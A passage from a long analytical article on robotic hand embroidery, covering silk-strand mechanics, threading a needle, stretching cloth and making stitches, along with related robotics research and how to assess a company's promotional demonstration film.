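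The protection fails when only some of the fibres take the load. A single fibre breaks at about 0.06 newtons, so if the edge of a pad catches one while the rest of the strand slides on, that fibre may snap without noticeably changing the total pull. Two or three such breaks leave a one-sixteenth strand fuzzy and much weaker.

Short lengths are riskier than long ones. Silk is stiff along its length, so a small movement of the fingers can change the tension a great deal:

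change in tension = E × A × (change in length / length)

E is the stiffness of silk, about 10,000 newtons per square millimetre, and A is the area of actual silk in the strand, about 0.00066 mm². If two fingers hold a taut sixteenth strand 100 mm apart, a position error of 0.2 mm changes the tension by about 0.013 newtons, which hardly matters. If they hold it 10 mm apart, the same error changes the tension by 0.13 newtons, or about 40 per cent of what the strand can bear. If the error brings the fingers closer together, the strand goes slack and the fibres drift back together.

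Stored positions therefore work poorly for controlling tension, as well as for finding the gap. The controller should let the fingers give way a little to keep the pull constant. An embroiderer's soft hands do this without calculation. A long free length of silk makes small errors matter less, for a person or a robot.

### When the thread bends round a finger

Thread that bends round a finger rubs against it, and the tension rises from one side of the bend to the other. The capstan equation, which gave the friction losses in a tendon-driven hand, also gives the largest difference in tension before the thread slides:

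T(tight) = T(slack) × e^(μθ)

As before, θ is the total bend and μ is the coefficient of friction. The formula does not include the finger's width, so a slim finger is no gentler than a thick one in this respect.

With μ at 0.4, pulling a thread round a quarter turn takes 1.9 times the tension on the slack side. A half turn takes 3.5 times, and a full turn more than 12. If one finger keeps a sixteenth strand taut with 0.02 newtons, and the strand makes a half turn round another finger, moving it takes a pull of 0.07 newtons, which is safe. A full turn raises the pull to 0.25 newtons, which is close to breaking the strand. One and a quarter turns raise it to 0.46 newtons, so the strand snaps before it slides.

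Angles add up along the thread, so a strand that weaves past three fingers and bends by 60 degrees at each has gone through a half turn. Soft silicone can also have a much higher friction coefficient than the 0.4 in this example. With a coefficient of 1, a half turn multiplies the tension by 23, and the same strand breaks. If the robot's pads have that much friction, several fingers working on one strand will have to touch it at shallow angles or move along with it.

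The friction the equation describes helps the embroiderer when she wants to hold the silk. A hitch round an awl can resist a firm pull without a knot and without pinching that would crush the fibres. A robot could likewise anchor the far end of the thread on a post instead of holding it with two fingers.

### Getting the strand through the eye

People often use a threader instead of pushing limp thread through a needle's eye. Needle 'n Thread's *tool talk sweet threaders swell scissors* (2022) recommends one-piece threaders with a hook, sold in several sizes. The micro version fits crewel (embroidery) needles of size 12 and larger and suits fine silk. The hook goes through the eye, catches the thread and pulls it back through. A robot could do the same, and a stiff metal hook would be far easier to aim than silk. But according to Liu, the hand in the video holds an embroidery needle and passes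 the thread through the eye.

The hand first has to grip the strand close to its end, because a free end droops and buckles. The textbook formula for the push at which a thin rod buckles when one end is held and the other is free is

P = π²EI / (4L²)

L is the free length, E the stiffness of the material, and I a measure of how the cross-section resists bending. For a sixteenth strand whose six fibres slide freely past each other, with 2 mm sticking out from the fingers, P is about 0.00004 newtons, less than a hundredth of the fingertip sensor's stated resolution of 0.005 newtons. If a robot pushed such a strand against the rim of the needle's eye, the strand would fold without the sensor detecting the contact.

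Halving the free length makes the end four times harder to buckle. Sticking the fibres together also helps, which is why people wet the end of a thread. If moisture bound the six fibres into a solid rod, the strand would be six times stiffer than with the fibres loose. Neither change raises the force enough for the fingertip to detect, so the hand needs vision to track the end of the strand.

Finding the eye is hard for a camera too. For ten pixels to span the eye's 0.15 mm width, each must cover 0.015 mm. An image 2,000 pixels wide would then show only 30 mm of the scene, so the camera has to be close or have a long lens, and the robot's own fingers tend to get in the way. A fingertip sensor could help find the needle's direction, but its points are 0.04 mm apart, so only three or four would fit across the eye, and the gel would barely bulge into such a narrow gap.

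The hand must then align the strand with the needle's eye. A quarter strand, 0.075 mm wide, leaves less than 0.04 mm of clearance on each side, and a sixteenth leaves 0.056 mm. If the hand went to a stored position and its errors were spread evenly over ±0.2 mm, a sixteenth strand would enter the eye about 28 per cent of the time, and a quarter strand about 19 per cent. These estimates are too high, because they assume that the end of the strand is straight and the needle has not moved.

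The needle must also face the right way. If it is turned by an angle φ about its long axis, the straight gap through the eye narrows to

w cos φ − t sin φ

where w is the width of the eye and t the thickness of the needle. With an eye 0.15 mm wide in a needle 0.4 mm thick, a turn of 10 degrees cuts the gap to 0.078 mm, and at 20 degrees it has practically closed. Rolling a needle by 10 degrees between two soft pads takes very little movement, so the hand may need to correct the angle just before it inserts the thread.

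Once the strand enters the eye, other fingers or a second hand must catch its end on the far side. With 2 mm of strand free and a needle 0.4 mm thick, at most 1.6 mm comes through before the fingers holding the strand hit the needle. A longer free end would be easier to catch, but doubling its length makes the strand buckle under a quarter of the force. Embroiderers face the same trade-off and solve it by dampening the end and relying on good eyesight.

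The hand then draws the strand through. Liu notes that the pull between hand, needle and thread keeps changing as it does so, which requires force control in real time. If the fingers holding the needle are too loose, the thread drags the needle round. If the fingers pulling the thread let go too early, the short end slips back out, because silk is smooth and isn't tied to the eye.

### How threading goes wrong

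The most likely failure is a bent tip, because the strand buckles easily. The end catches on the rim of the needle's eye and folds back, doubling the strand's width. A folded sixteenth strand is only about 0.075 mm wide and may still go through, but a folded quarter strand is as wide as the eye and jams.

Frayed ends are harder to spot. If five fibres of a one-sixteenth strand enter the eye and one goes round the outside, the strand looks threaded. As the hand pulls it through, the stray fibre catches on the needle and either breaks or pushes the others into a small knot of fluff. An embroiderer usually trims the end and starts again. A robot could do the same, but it would need to detect the stray fibre, which at 0.012 mm is narrower than the width one pixel covers in the earlier camera example.

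A strand that passes behind the needle is the failure most likely to be mistaken for successful threading, either in person or on camera. From the front, the strand appears to cross the eye and come out on both sides, as a threaded strand would. A second camera at a different angle can show the difference. Pulling the strand sideways is a simpler check, because the needle moves with the strand only if it is threaded.

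### Following a cable by touch

Robots learned to handle thread-like objects using cables, which are much thicker than silk thread. In *Cable Manipulation with a Tactile-Reactive Gripper* (2019), She, Wang and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to make a robot follow a cable the way people follow a headphone cable, pinching it loosely and sliding their fingers along it until they reach the plug. One gripper, bolted to the table, held the start of the cable while a second, on a robot arm, slid along it. The robot followed the cable by touch alone, using GelSight sensors on its fingers.

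They divided the work between two controllers. One adjusted the grip up to 60 times a second. It measured how far the cable dragged the dots on the sensor's surface, which is roughly proportional to friction, and loosened or tightened the fingers to keep that drag near a target. The other tracked the cable's position and angle across the fingers and the direction from which it was being pulled, and steered the arm to keep the cable centred. The researchers fitted the steering model to about 2,000 data points from a single cable.

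When the arm moved in a straight line without feedback, the gripper followed only 36 per cent of the cable before losing it. With both controllers, it followed 98.2 per cent of the total length across five cables and ropes, at up to 65 mm a second. The gripper could stop and take a fresh hold whenever the cable was about to escape. When the straight-line method was also allowed to do this, it too reached the end of the cable, though more slowly. The steering mainly reduced the number of fresh holds.

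She and colleagues found that the most difficult sample to follow was a thin, light nylon rope, because the part still to be followed moved along with the gripper. The easiest was a thin but stiff USB cable. Silk is at the difficult end of that range. They also found that a firmer grip gives a clearer imprint on the sensor but makes the cable harder to slide. There may be no grip that works for a split strand, because one light enough to let the strand slide may leave no visible groove.

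At the end of the cable, the robot felt the plug, lined it up with a socket whose position it already knew, and pushed it in. In a separate test of insertion alone, it succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts. *Cable Routing and Assembly using Tactile-driven Motion Primitives* (Wilson et al., 2023) built on this work. Its robot followed a cable on a board, wrapped it round a peg, threaded it through a slot and plugged in a USB connector. Threading the slot is the step most like threading a needle, although a cable is stiff enough for a robot to push.

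### Threading a needle by touch

*Precise Robotic Needle-Threading with Tactile Perception and Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reviews several ways engineers tried to thread a needle by robot before they used touch. One group tracked the end of the thread with a laser scanner. Another trained a policy on human demonstrations, with one camera view for the wider scene and a sharper one for the detail. In 2015 a third group spun the thread so fast that it behaved almost like a rigid rod, and watched it with a high-speed camera. Spinning got around the buckling problem, but it required a purpose-built machine and a person to load the thread.

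Yu and colleagues used two robot arms. One held the thread between fingers with camera-based touch sensors. The other pressed a similar sensor against the back of the needle's eye, so that thread coming through would poke the sensor's gel. The needle stood in a fixed base, and the thread hung from a spool with a brake.

To find the end of the thread, the first arm slid its fingers down the hanging length twice. On the first pass, it went all the way to the tip and measured the distance. On the second, it stopped slightly short, leaving a tail sticking out of the fingers. A neural network then estimated the tip's position, allowing for the bend caused by gravity. For each thread, the researchers moved the tail to 500 random positions and measured the tip by hand. They used 400 of the measurements for training and 100 for testing. The average error ranged from 1.7 to 4.1 mm, depending on the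 thread.

Such an error is several times the width of the smallest eye, so the robot couldn't insert the thread directly. It poked the gel, used the touch image to see where the tip had landed relative to the eye, moved sideways and tried again. A policy chose each move. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, entirely in simulation, on one thread and one needle. They gave it only the positions of the tip and the eye instead of the full touch image, so the simulation did not have to reproduce every detail of the gel. The policy worked on the real robot without further training. Finding the end of the thread took one or two minutes, and the robot then needed an average of 3.4 moves, which took less than a minute.

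The researchers tested nine combinations of thread and needle, with 20 needle positions for each. The policy behind their main result succeeded in 63 per cent of the 180 attempts. A simpler method, which measured the gap between thread and eye in the image and moved the gripper by that amount, succeeded in 47 per cent. With so many attempts, the difference is unlikely to be chance. But the simpler method also appears to have used the imprint on the touch sensor, so the comparison is better evidence for learned movement than for touch. With the thinnest thread and the smallest eye, the policy succeeded ten times out of 20 and the simpler method seven, which is too small a difference to mean much.

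The robot counted the pixels where the thread dented the gel and classed the needle as threaded if more than half lay inside the eye. This test catches a thread that passes behind the needle, which an ordinary camera might miss. It does not require grasping the end and pulling the thread through, so the 63 per cent success rate covers only alignment and insertion.

The needles and threads were coarse by Suzhou standards. The smallest needle eye was 0.6 mm wide and 7.5 mm long, four times as wide as the one in Agilink's film. The threads were nylon, metal and glass fibre, and the thinnest was 0.2 mm thick. Yu and colleagues report that the method could not handle soft sewing thread, because it left no imprint on the gel. As a material, silk fibre is about as stiff as nylon, but a split strand is a loose bundle of extremely thin fibres. By the buckling formula, a solid nylon thread 0.2 mm thick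 is about 10,000 times harder to bend than a sixteenth strand of silk, so it can press into a gel where the silk would fold.

### Later robots with needle and thread

Another Chinese company had shown a robot embroidering before Agilink released its film. At a live event on 22 December 2025, a humanoid robot made by TARS Robotics threaded a needle and stitched a logo with both hands, as Ngo (2025) reported in *China's TARS humanoid robot becomes world's first to achieve two-handed stitching*. The company's announcement, published by AgriTechTomorrow as *TARS Demonstrates a Robot That Can Perform Hand Embroidery* (2025), attributes the result to sub-millimetre precision, adaptive grip force and coordination between the hands.

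Failed attempts are harder to hide from a live audience, so this performance is in one way stronger evidence than an edited film, but a single performance can't give a success rate. The performance also weakens Medvedev's claim that Agilink's robot was the first in the world, which can now be true only in a narrower sense, such as the first to work with finely split silk. The TARS robot and Linkerbot's hands had already threaded needles, so splitting the silk is the more novel part of what Agilink showed. It is also the part in which the teacher helped most.

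A surgical needle usually comes with its thread attached, so research on surgical robots has concentrated on what happens after threading. *Reeling It In* (Yip, 2026) describes a robot that uses the thread to recover a dropped needle. Grasping a slippery needle directly can pinch the tissue underneath or make the needle jump. The robot instead works out the shape of the thread from camera images, picks a safe place to grasp it, lifts it, and follows it with two arms to the needle. This works even when the needle is out of sight. An embroidery robot could recover a dropped needle in a similar way if the silk was strong enough and stayed in the eye.

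Loose thread also causes trouble once the needle is in use. *STITCH 2.0* (2025) describes a suturing robot whose thread tangled when it lay behind the needle as the robot pulled the needle out. Moving the thread aside did not always work, because it often sprang back. The robot therefore sweeps the thread round to the front before each pull, unless it is already there. It also grasps the needle 2 mm back from the tip to avoid blunting the point. Silk is lighter than suture thread and would probably spring back less, but it would cling more easily to a fingertip or the cloth.

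## Stretching the fabric and making stitches

After threading the needle, the embroiderer stretches the silk, because loose silk gives way in front of the needle and bunches up when she pulls the thread. Cloth is hard to grip for much the same reasons as thread. In Wang Xiaqin's *机器人会“踩”缝纫机了* (2026), Lou Lingtong, whose company makes a robot that works at a sewing machine, compares handling soft fabric to grabbing tofu, which deforms if gripped too hard and slips away if held too loosely.

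### Why the cloth must be tight and even

Until the needle breaks through, a stretched cloth sinks under its point by roughly

δ = F / (2πT) × ln(R / r)

F is the force of the push, T the tension per metre of the cloth's width, R the distance from the needle to the frame, and r the radius of the needle. With a push of 0.2 newtons, a needle 0.4 mm thick and a frame 100 mm away on all sides, the cloth sinks about 2 mm at a tension of 100 newtons per metre, and about 10 mm at a fifth of that tension. If the needle leans by 10 degrees, its point also drifts sideways as the cloth sinks, by 0.35 mm on the tight cloth and 1.8 mm on the slack one, which is enough to misplace a stitch.

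Slack cloth also puckers, because tightening the thread pulls the two ends of the stitch towards each other and folds the cloth between them. On a frame, the tension in the cloth resists that pull.

Too much tension causes the opposite fault. If the frame stretches the cloth by 1 per cent, a stitch that lies flat across 10 mm of it will span only 9.9 mm when the cloth comes off and shrinks back. The thread keeps its length, and the surplus lifts into an arch of height

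h = √(3se / 8)

where s is the length of the stitch and e the surplus thread. Here, 0.1 mm of surplus makes an arch 0.6 mm high. Keeping the finished piece stretched on a backing avoids most of the problem.

The pull has to be even as well. Woven cloth has lengthwise and crosswise threads that should meet at right angles. If the embroiderer mounts the cloth with that angle off by three degrees, a flower 100 mm tall will lean about 5 mm to one side at the top when the cloth springs back.

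### How much of the framing the robot did

Agilink's English release refers to an embroidery hoop, which is usually a pair of rings that trap the cloth between them. Kardoudi calls it a frame, which fits the steps Liu names much better. Large pieces of Suzhou embroidery usually go on a rectangular frame with a roller at each end and bars that hold the rollers apart.

Liu lists four steps and the part of the hand each one needs. The fingertips pinch a thin cord, which on a traditional frame wedges the edge of the cloth into a groove in the roller. The whole palm presses the silk flat as it winds onto the roller. The web between thumb and forefinger then spreads what Liu calls the "fan", probably by fitting the side bars. The pads of the fingers thread a lacing cord through a row of small holes.

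Winding the cloth onto the roller is the easiest step to get slightly wrong. If silk stretches by 1 per cent at 100 newtons per metre, and one end of the roller takes up 1 mm more than the other over a length of 300 mm, the tension on that side rises by about 33 newtons per metre, or a third. The palm sensors could help find a wrinkle before the next layer covers it. Winding is also the only part of embroidery where the hand's strength matters. At 100 newtons per metre, a cloth 300 mm wide pulls with a total force of 30 newtons, about the weight of the 3 kg the manufacturer says the hand can hold.

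Liu includes framing among the robot's lessons but does not report whether the hand did all four steps in a row, or whether someone steadied the frame or did the final tightening. Someone presumably cut the cloth, drew the design on it and laid out the parts of the frame. In the last scene, the hand works on embroidery already under way, so the cloth had been framed before the scene began. Neither Liu's account nor Agilink's release links this cloth to the one the robot stretched. The evidence supports the claim that the hand practised framing, but not that it framed a cloth and then embroidered it.

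### One stitch from start to finish

Antipov writes that the system controls the needle's position, the thread's tension and the force on the cloth while stitching. The importance of each changes during a single stitch.

The hand first brings the needle's point to where it should enter the fabric. In flat stitch the strands lie side by side with no cloth showing between them, so with a one-sixteenth strand each entry point should be about 0.04 mm from the last. The hand's stated repeatability is ±0.2 mm, a range ten times as wide as that spacing, so a camera has to track both the point and the previous stitch to let the hand correct the gap. If the gap is too wide, a stripe of bare cloth shows, and if it is too narrow, the needle pierces the neighbouring strand and frays it.

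The weave also adds error. In a silk with 50 threads per centimetre, the gaps are 0.2 mm apart, and a needle point that lands on a thread tends to slide into the gap beside it. Several fine embroidery strands may have to share a gap, or the embroiderer may have to pierce a thread of the cloth.

The hand next pushes the needle through the fabric. The resistance rises until the point is through and then drops, and a fingertip that can register 0.005 newtons should easily track a push of 0.2 newtons. If the friction coefficient is 0.4, each of two fingertips has to press with at least 0.25 newtons to stop the needle sliding backwards under that push, which is five times the light pinch that suits a thread. The hand must ease off as soon as the resistance drops, or its fingers will follow the needle down and dent the cloth.

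The needle now has to pass from one hand to the other. At a standing frame, an embroiderer usually keeps one hand above the cloth and the other below, and the lower hand takes the tip before the upper one lets go. A robot needs to sense that the second grip is secure. The groove the needle makes in the gel is a better sign of this than the needle's weight, which is only about 0.0002 newtons for a steel needle 25 mm long. A needle dropped during the handover may hang in the cloth or fall through. Even a successful handover usually leaves the needle at a slightly different angle, so the robot has to find the tip again.

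Bringing the needle back up is harder because the cloth hides the lower hand from a camera above it. The needle has to come up at an exact spot that neither the embroiderer nor the robot can see from below. One solution is to press the point gently against the underside, look for the bump on top, and adjust before pushing through. Neither Liu nor Agilink explains who or what took the needle under the cloth in the film. It could have been a second robot hand, the teacher, or the same hand reaching round the frame.

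Then the hand pulls the thread through the cloth. Each stitch uses 10 mm of silk (5 mm on the front and 5 mm on the back), so 400 mm of usable silk is enough for 40 stitches. The silk nearest the needle goes through the cloth almost 40 times, and each pass can roughen it. The controller has to track the drag on the thread, because a sudden rise means a knot or a snag.

The hand's safe pulling speed depends on how much thread is left. At the speed and delay in the earlier sliding-thread example, the hand travels 4 mm too far after a snag. With 400 mm of one-sixteenth strand free, this adds about 0.07 newtons of tension, which the silk can bear. Once 50 mm or less is left, it adds more than 0.5 newtons, and the strand breaks at about 0.3. The hand should therefore slow down as the stitch closes.

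The last step is setting the tension, where an error of a fraction of a millimetre is visible. By the arch formula, 0.2 mm too much thread in a 5 mm stitch leaves a loop about 0.6 mm high. Pulling the thread 0.2 mm too far does less harm at first, because it adds less than 0.03 newtons of tension when spread over 50 mm of free strand.

But small pulls add up across a petal. About 26 one-sixteenth strands fit side by side in a millimetre. Cloth at 100 newtons per metre has 0.1 newtons of tension in each millimetre of width, so it starts to go slack between the ends of the stitches once every strand keeps a pull of about 0.004 newtons. That is below the fingertip's stated resolution, so the hand could pucker the silk without detecting the pull. A tighter frame would raise this limit but not remove it. The robot would have to judge the end of the stitch largely as an embroiderer does, by looking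 at whether the strand lies flat and the cloth stays smooth.

According to Liu, the hand has to make fine fingertip movements to correct errors in position during joint embroidery. Liu does not report how many stitches the hand made or give a measure of how well it placed them.

### What a trained embroiderer adds

A child can learn to make a single neat stitch. Zhang Lixing, an embroiderer from Zhenhu, started at 10 and could finish whole pieces quickly and independently by 16, according to China.com's *“APEC围巾”就是底气！90后绣娘穿着苏绣上党代会* (2026). Much of what embroiderers learn in between is how stitches work together.

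Cai Meiying's team spent five years on a silk version of *Prosperous Suzhou*, an 18th-century painted scroll. In Shen Zhao's profile *苏绣大师蔡梅英* (2026), Cai explains that the work needed fine lines, short stitches and many colours, and that the direction of each stitch mattered. The team used more than ten types of stitch and measured the straight lines with a ruler. After each section, everyone compared it with the original together. If a colour or a transition from light to dark looked wrong, they unpicked it and started again.

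The direction of the stitches changes how silk looks because the shiny strands reflect light differently at different angles. A petal can therefore appear to curve even in a single colour. For gradual shading, the embroiderer also changes the colour or thickness of the strand and staggers the ends of the stitches to avoid a visible border. A robot that could copy one stitch perfectly would still need to detect where a border was forming.

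A short film also gives little sense of how much work embroidery takes. Xu Yuanyuan's *云锦遇见苏绣* (2026) reports that a single peony by Yao Jianping's team took nearly 290,000 stitches. At one stitch every five seconds, that would take about 50 eight-hour days. At one a minute, a plausible pace for a robot run cautiously, it would take about 600.

In double-sided embroidery, the back of the cloth is a second picture, so embroiderers can't hide mistakes there, as beginners do, or leave visible knots or trailing ends. The needle also has to pass between the stitches on the far side without catching them. Zhang describes an especially difficult version in which the two sides share an outline but differ in pattern, stitch and colour. None of the accounts of Agilink's film mentions shading or double-sided work by the robot.

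### The TARS humanoid

The TARS Robotics humanoid stitched the company's logo nine months before Agilink released its film. Khaleej Times' *Chinese embodied AI startup makes debut with precision robotics demonstration* (2026), a promotional article, says the logo spelled "TARS" and the robot inserted the needle, pierced the cloth and pulled the thread. It dates the event to 19 December, while Ngo gives the 22nd. The company may have held the event on the 19th and publicised it a few days later.

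It is less certain that the public saw the whole performance. TARS's announcement refers to a live event, but SlashGear's *Chinese Company Claims This AI Robot Just Achieved A World's-First Dexterity Feat* found only one video online and says no complete recording exists. The video shows no technicians or reporters and includes some computer animation. A live audience would be a strong check on editing only if someone in it had given an independent account, and all the details above seem to come from the company. Agilink's film is slightly better evidence on this point because Liu reports that it contains no animation.

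A finished logo, however, is a clearer result than a contribution to someone else's embroidery, because a viewer can see whether the letters are legible. Neither company gives the figures needed for a proper comparison, such as the number of stitches, the time taken and the number of failed attempts. No account describes the TARS robot splitting its thread or stretching its cloth, so it seems that Agilink attempted more of the steps in embroidery but TARS completed more of a design.

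TARS has since moved towards industrial work. JRJ's *它石智航AWE3.7“十天连发”引关注！* (2026) reports that in March TARS's A1 robot set a Guinness record for the most sub-millimetre wire-harness assemblies in an hour. A timed count is better evidence of repeatable skill than a logo, although wire is much stiffer than silk. The article also expresses doubt about how soon the company's general-purpose software will be ready for wide use, partly because recording human demonstrations is expensive.

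### Robots that suture

Suturing is the more useful comparison because researchers in surgical robotics publish success rates. Its basic movements are similar to those in embroidery. The robot positions the needle's point, pushes the needle through, grips it on the other side and pulls the thread.

*Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) describes a small trial in which a surgeon sewed a wound in artificial tissue while a robot did the assistant's job of following the thread. After each stitch, the robot had to grasp the loose thread without making the surgeon stop. Over five rounds of five stitches, it did so 23 times out of 25. In two rounds, the gripper went well wide of the thread on the fifth stitch, and the surgeon had to put down an instrument to correct it.

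The surgeon did all the needlework in that trial, so the 92 per cent figure measures assistance with stitching, not stitching itself. Agilink's joint embroidery may be closer to this arrangement than to independent work. A similar count of how often Fu had to step in would be very useful.

Results are weaker for robots that do the whole job. *SutureBot* (2025), which presents a standard test for suturing from start to finish, notes that learned policies often succeed at single steps, such as lifting the needle or tying a knot, but do not address long sequences or the precision that suturing requires. An earlier system, SurgicAI, completed the whole task half the time, but only in simulation. Before *SutureBot*, the datasets made for this purpose contained fewer than 200 recordings in total, so a shortage of examples may explain some of the difficulty.

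The typical faults are familiar from embroidery. According to *STITCH 2.0*, the previous version of that robot kept dropping the needle, tangling the thread and crossing its stitches. The new version chooses the entry points from a three-dimensional view of the wound and tracks the needle with an extended Kalman filter. This is a method for combining a prediction, based on how the gripper has moved, with a noisy measurement from the camera. In its simplest form,

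estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the camera is more accurate. If the prediction is typically wrong by 0.3 mm and the camera by 0.6 mm, the best K is 0.2, and the combined error falls to about 0.27 mm. The improvement is modest for one picture but builds up over many, and the prediction continues when tissue hides the needle. The same method would suit a needle that repeatedly disappears under a cloth.

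Surgical robots have some advantages over Agilink's hand. Their metal jaws hold the needle more firmly than soft fingertips, and suture thread is far stronger than split silk. Surgeons also place stitches a few millimetres apart, roughly a hundred times the spacing of one-sixteenth strands in flat stitch. These robots still drop needles and lose threads, which is a good reason to want performance figures for the embroidery.

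### How an embroidery machine avoids the problem

A computer-controlled embroidery machine can sew several hundred stitches a minute without touch sensing in its needle. Its designers changed the stitch so that the machine never has to let go of the needle.

The needle has its eye near the point and is clamped to a bar that only moves up and down. Motors shift the hoop sideways between strokes, following coordinates in the design file. When the needle goes down, it takes a loop of the upper thread through the cloth. As the needle starts to rise, the loop opens slightly, and a rotating hook underneath catches it and carries it around the bobbin, a small spool that holds a second thread. A lever then pulls up the slack, and the two threads lock together in the cloth.

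The machine avoids most of the steps that make a hand stitch difficult. Its needle always meets the cloth at the same place in the machine, so the machine does not have to locate that point. The needle goes back out through the hole it entered, so it does not have to be passed between hands. The machine also never pulls the whole working thread through a hole.

The machine also controls tension mechanically, by running the upper thread between two discs that squeeze it. *Before You Rethread Your Machine*, from the retailer Linda's Electric Quilters, explains that loops under the fabric often mean the thread isn't properly seated between the discs. Raising the presser foot, which holds the cloth down, opens the discs so the thread can slip in. A machine can make loose loops just as a hand can, but once a person corrects the cause, the setting works for thousands of stitches.

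Agilink set its robot the task of framing the cloth, which operators of ordinary embroidery machines still do themselves, usually with a hoop tightened by a screw. EmbroideryWise's *Magnetic Embroidery Hoops* (2026) describes hoops that use magnets instead, which clamp thick or delicate fabric flat without leaving the marks known as hoop burn.

At 800 stitches a minute, a machine could make 290,000 stitches in about six hours, but the result would not match Yao's peony. The lever draws several centimetres of thread back and forth for every few millimetres that go into the cloth, so each part of the thread rubs through the needle's eye many times. Machine thread is twisted to withstand this, whereas a strand of six loose silk fibres would soon fray. Without such strands, the machine loses much of the smooth sheen of flat stitch and the freedom to thin a line halfway along a leaf.

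The bobbin thread also makes the back of the cloth look different from the front. A machine can make a simple design presentable on both sides by using the same colour above and below, but its usual stitch can't produce two different pictures within one outline. The design file fixes every stitch before the work begins, so if the silk shifts or a colour looks wrong beside its neighbour, the machine carries on, while Cai's team would stop and unpick the stitches.

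## How to judge the demonstration

Nobody outside Agilink seems to have had the chance to test the OmniHand 3 Ultra the way a buyer can test an embroidery machine, by running it for an hour and counting the faults. By early December 2026 there was apparently no research paper about the embroidery, live showing, independent test, or comment from an outside expert who had watched the hand work. The main evidence is still the September film, together with what Agilink and Liu wrote about it.

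How much the film proves depends on who or what controlled the hand, whether anyone cut or sped up the footage, how many attempts failed, what people set up or reset, whether the silk and needle were new to the system, and who judged the stitches. A careful viewer can check some of this, but only Agilink can supply the rest.

### Control, cuts and speed

It is hard to tell from a robot's movements whether a person is steering it. Teleoperated hands often hover before they touch something and make small corrections, but hands controlled by a policy may do the same, because engineers often train policies on recordings of teleoperation. An operator's glove at the edge of the picture would strongly suggest teleoperation, but not seeing one wouldn't rule it out. Nudging the needle during the task wouldn't distinguish the two either, since an operator would also react to the nudge.

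Neither Liu nor Antipov reports who controlled the hand during filming. Liu writes that the hand did the first splits of the silk itself, but is contrasting them with the later splits, where the teacher helped. The sentence implies that the teacher didn't touch the silk during the first splits, not that nobody was operating the robot. Agilink could settle the question with a short statement of how the hand was controlled in each shot. The statement should cover each shot separately because control can be mixed, for instance when an operator chooses which strand to pick up and software closes the fingers.

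A cut in the film matters most in the middle of a difficult action. For threading, a single shot should show the strand approaching the needle's eye, entering it and being caught on the far side, because a person could have threaded the needle during a cut. For a stitch, the shot should run from the needle's first contact with the cloth until the thread is tight. Liu describes several tasks, so the film presumably has cuts between them, which are harmless. Liu does not mention whether any task is shown from start to finish without a cut.

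A person in the picture makes it easier to notice sped-up footage, because people look wrong when they move too fast. The final scene has this advantage, since the teacher is beside the hand. In a shot of the robot alone, a falling object can serve as a clock. A dropped needle takes about 0.1 seconds to fall 50 mm, or three frames of ordinary video at 30 frames a second. At four times normal speed, the fall would take less than one frame. (Loose silk is no use for this, because air slows it too much.)

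Liu gives no times for the embroidery tasks. Agilink publishes times when it wants to show that a hand is ready for work. According to Jiang, it reported 8 minutes 30 seconds per round for its October factory trial, compared with 8 minutes for a skilled worker.

### Failed attempts

Anyone making a promotional film keeps the take that worked. If a hand succeeds with probability p in each take, the chance of at least one success in k takes is

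1 − (1 − p)^k

A hand that succeeds one time in ten has a 90 per cent chance of at least one success in 22 takes, which would take less than an hour to film at two minutes each. A clean clip of a threaded needle therefore can't show whether the hand hardly ever fails or fails nine times out of ten.

Viewers can sometimes spot traces of earlier attempts, such as stray needle holes in the cloth, scraps of silk on the table, or objects that jump between shots. But only the maker knows how many takes there were. To interpret that number, viewers would also need to know what the maker counts as a failure, including whether it covers a needle that the hand dropped and picked up again, or a stitch that the teacher straightened afterwards.

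Yu and colleagues counted every attempt in their needle-threading experiment, so readers know that their robot failed more than a third of the time. They could easily have made a film that showed only the successful attempts.

### Preparation and materials

The first frame of each shot is worth checking for signs of preparation. If the needle is already between the robot's fingers with its eye facing the right way, someone may have solved a large part of the threading problem beforehand. The same is true if someone has trimmed and dampened the end of the thread, or if a strand is already coming apart at the tip. Such preparation is reasonable if the maker explains it. Yu and colleagues described their set-up, so readers know which part of the job the robot did.

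Resets are harder to see because they can happen between shots, when a person may replace a snapped strand, recalibrate a fingertip or move the frame back to its starting position. It would be useful to know how many times a person stepped in per hour of work or per hundred stitches. Liu discloses the teacher's help, but does not say who put the needle in the hand or prepared the end of the thread.

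A hand may also do well because it has practised with the same needle and thread used in the film. That is fair in a demonstration, but another reel of silk may be drier, more tightly twisted or more slippery. The film shows different colours, but the engineers may have trained the system on all of those materials. The maker could list the materials used in training, or let a visitor bring a needle and some silk. Liu gives the width of the needle's eye but doesn't say what type of silk was used or whether the hand had handled it before.

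Liu also asserts that the abilities tested in embroidery can transfer to clothes, cables and the assembly of parts, but concedes at the end of the article that this transfer still needs testing in more real settings. The second statement is safer, because nothing in Liu's account shows that the skill carries over even to a different silk.

### Who judges the stitches

Ordinary video is a poor way to assess fine embroidery. A 4K picture is 3,840 pixels wide. If it shows a scene 200 mm wide, enough to include the whole hand, each pixel covers about 0.05 mm, more than the width of a one-sixteenth strand. The viewer can see the needle go in and out but not whether neighbouring strands lie evenly. For each strand to span four pixels, the scene would have to be less than 40 mm wide. Close-ups of both sides of the cloth, with a ruler in view, would be much more informative.

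Someone also has to judge whether the stitches are good. Fu is well qualified, but she worked with Agilink on the project, and Liu quotes no verdict from her or anyone else. It would be better if several embroiderers with no connection to the company ranked unlabelled samples from the robot, a first-year apprentice and Fu. If they could not tell the robot's stitches from the apprentice's, that would strongly support the claim that the robot had learned the basics.

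### Agilink's answers

The table marks each answer as disclosed by Agilink or Liu, visible in the film as Liu describes it, or unknown.

| Question | Disclosed | Visible | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Training for picking up thread used teleoperation data and reinforcement learning | – | Who or what controlled the hand during filming |
| Cuts and speed | No computer animation | Several separate tasks | Cuts within a task, playback speed, time taken |
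| Failed attempts | – | – | Number of takes and failures |
| Set-up and resets | The teacher helped with the later splits | The teacher beside the hand in the last scene | Who placed the needle, prepared the thread and reset the work |
| Materials | A needle's eye no wider than 0.15 mm | Silk, needle and cloth | Type of silk, and whether the hand had trained on these materials |
| Judging | Fu taught the skills | A piece of embroidery under way | Who assessed the stitches, and by what standard |

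Companies rarely put such details in a press release, so the gaps are not evidence that Agilink is hiding anything. But Agilink could easily fill most of them, since its engineers presumably know how they controlled the hand and roughly how many takes they needed.

### What the success rates add up to

Even a hand that is good at each task can be poor at the whole job. Suppose it completes each of the four skills (splitting, threading, framing and stitching) 90 per cent of the time, provided the one before went well. The chance that all four succeed is

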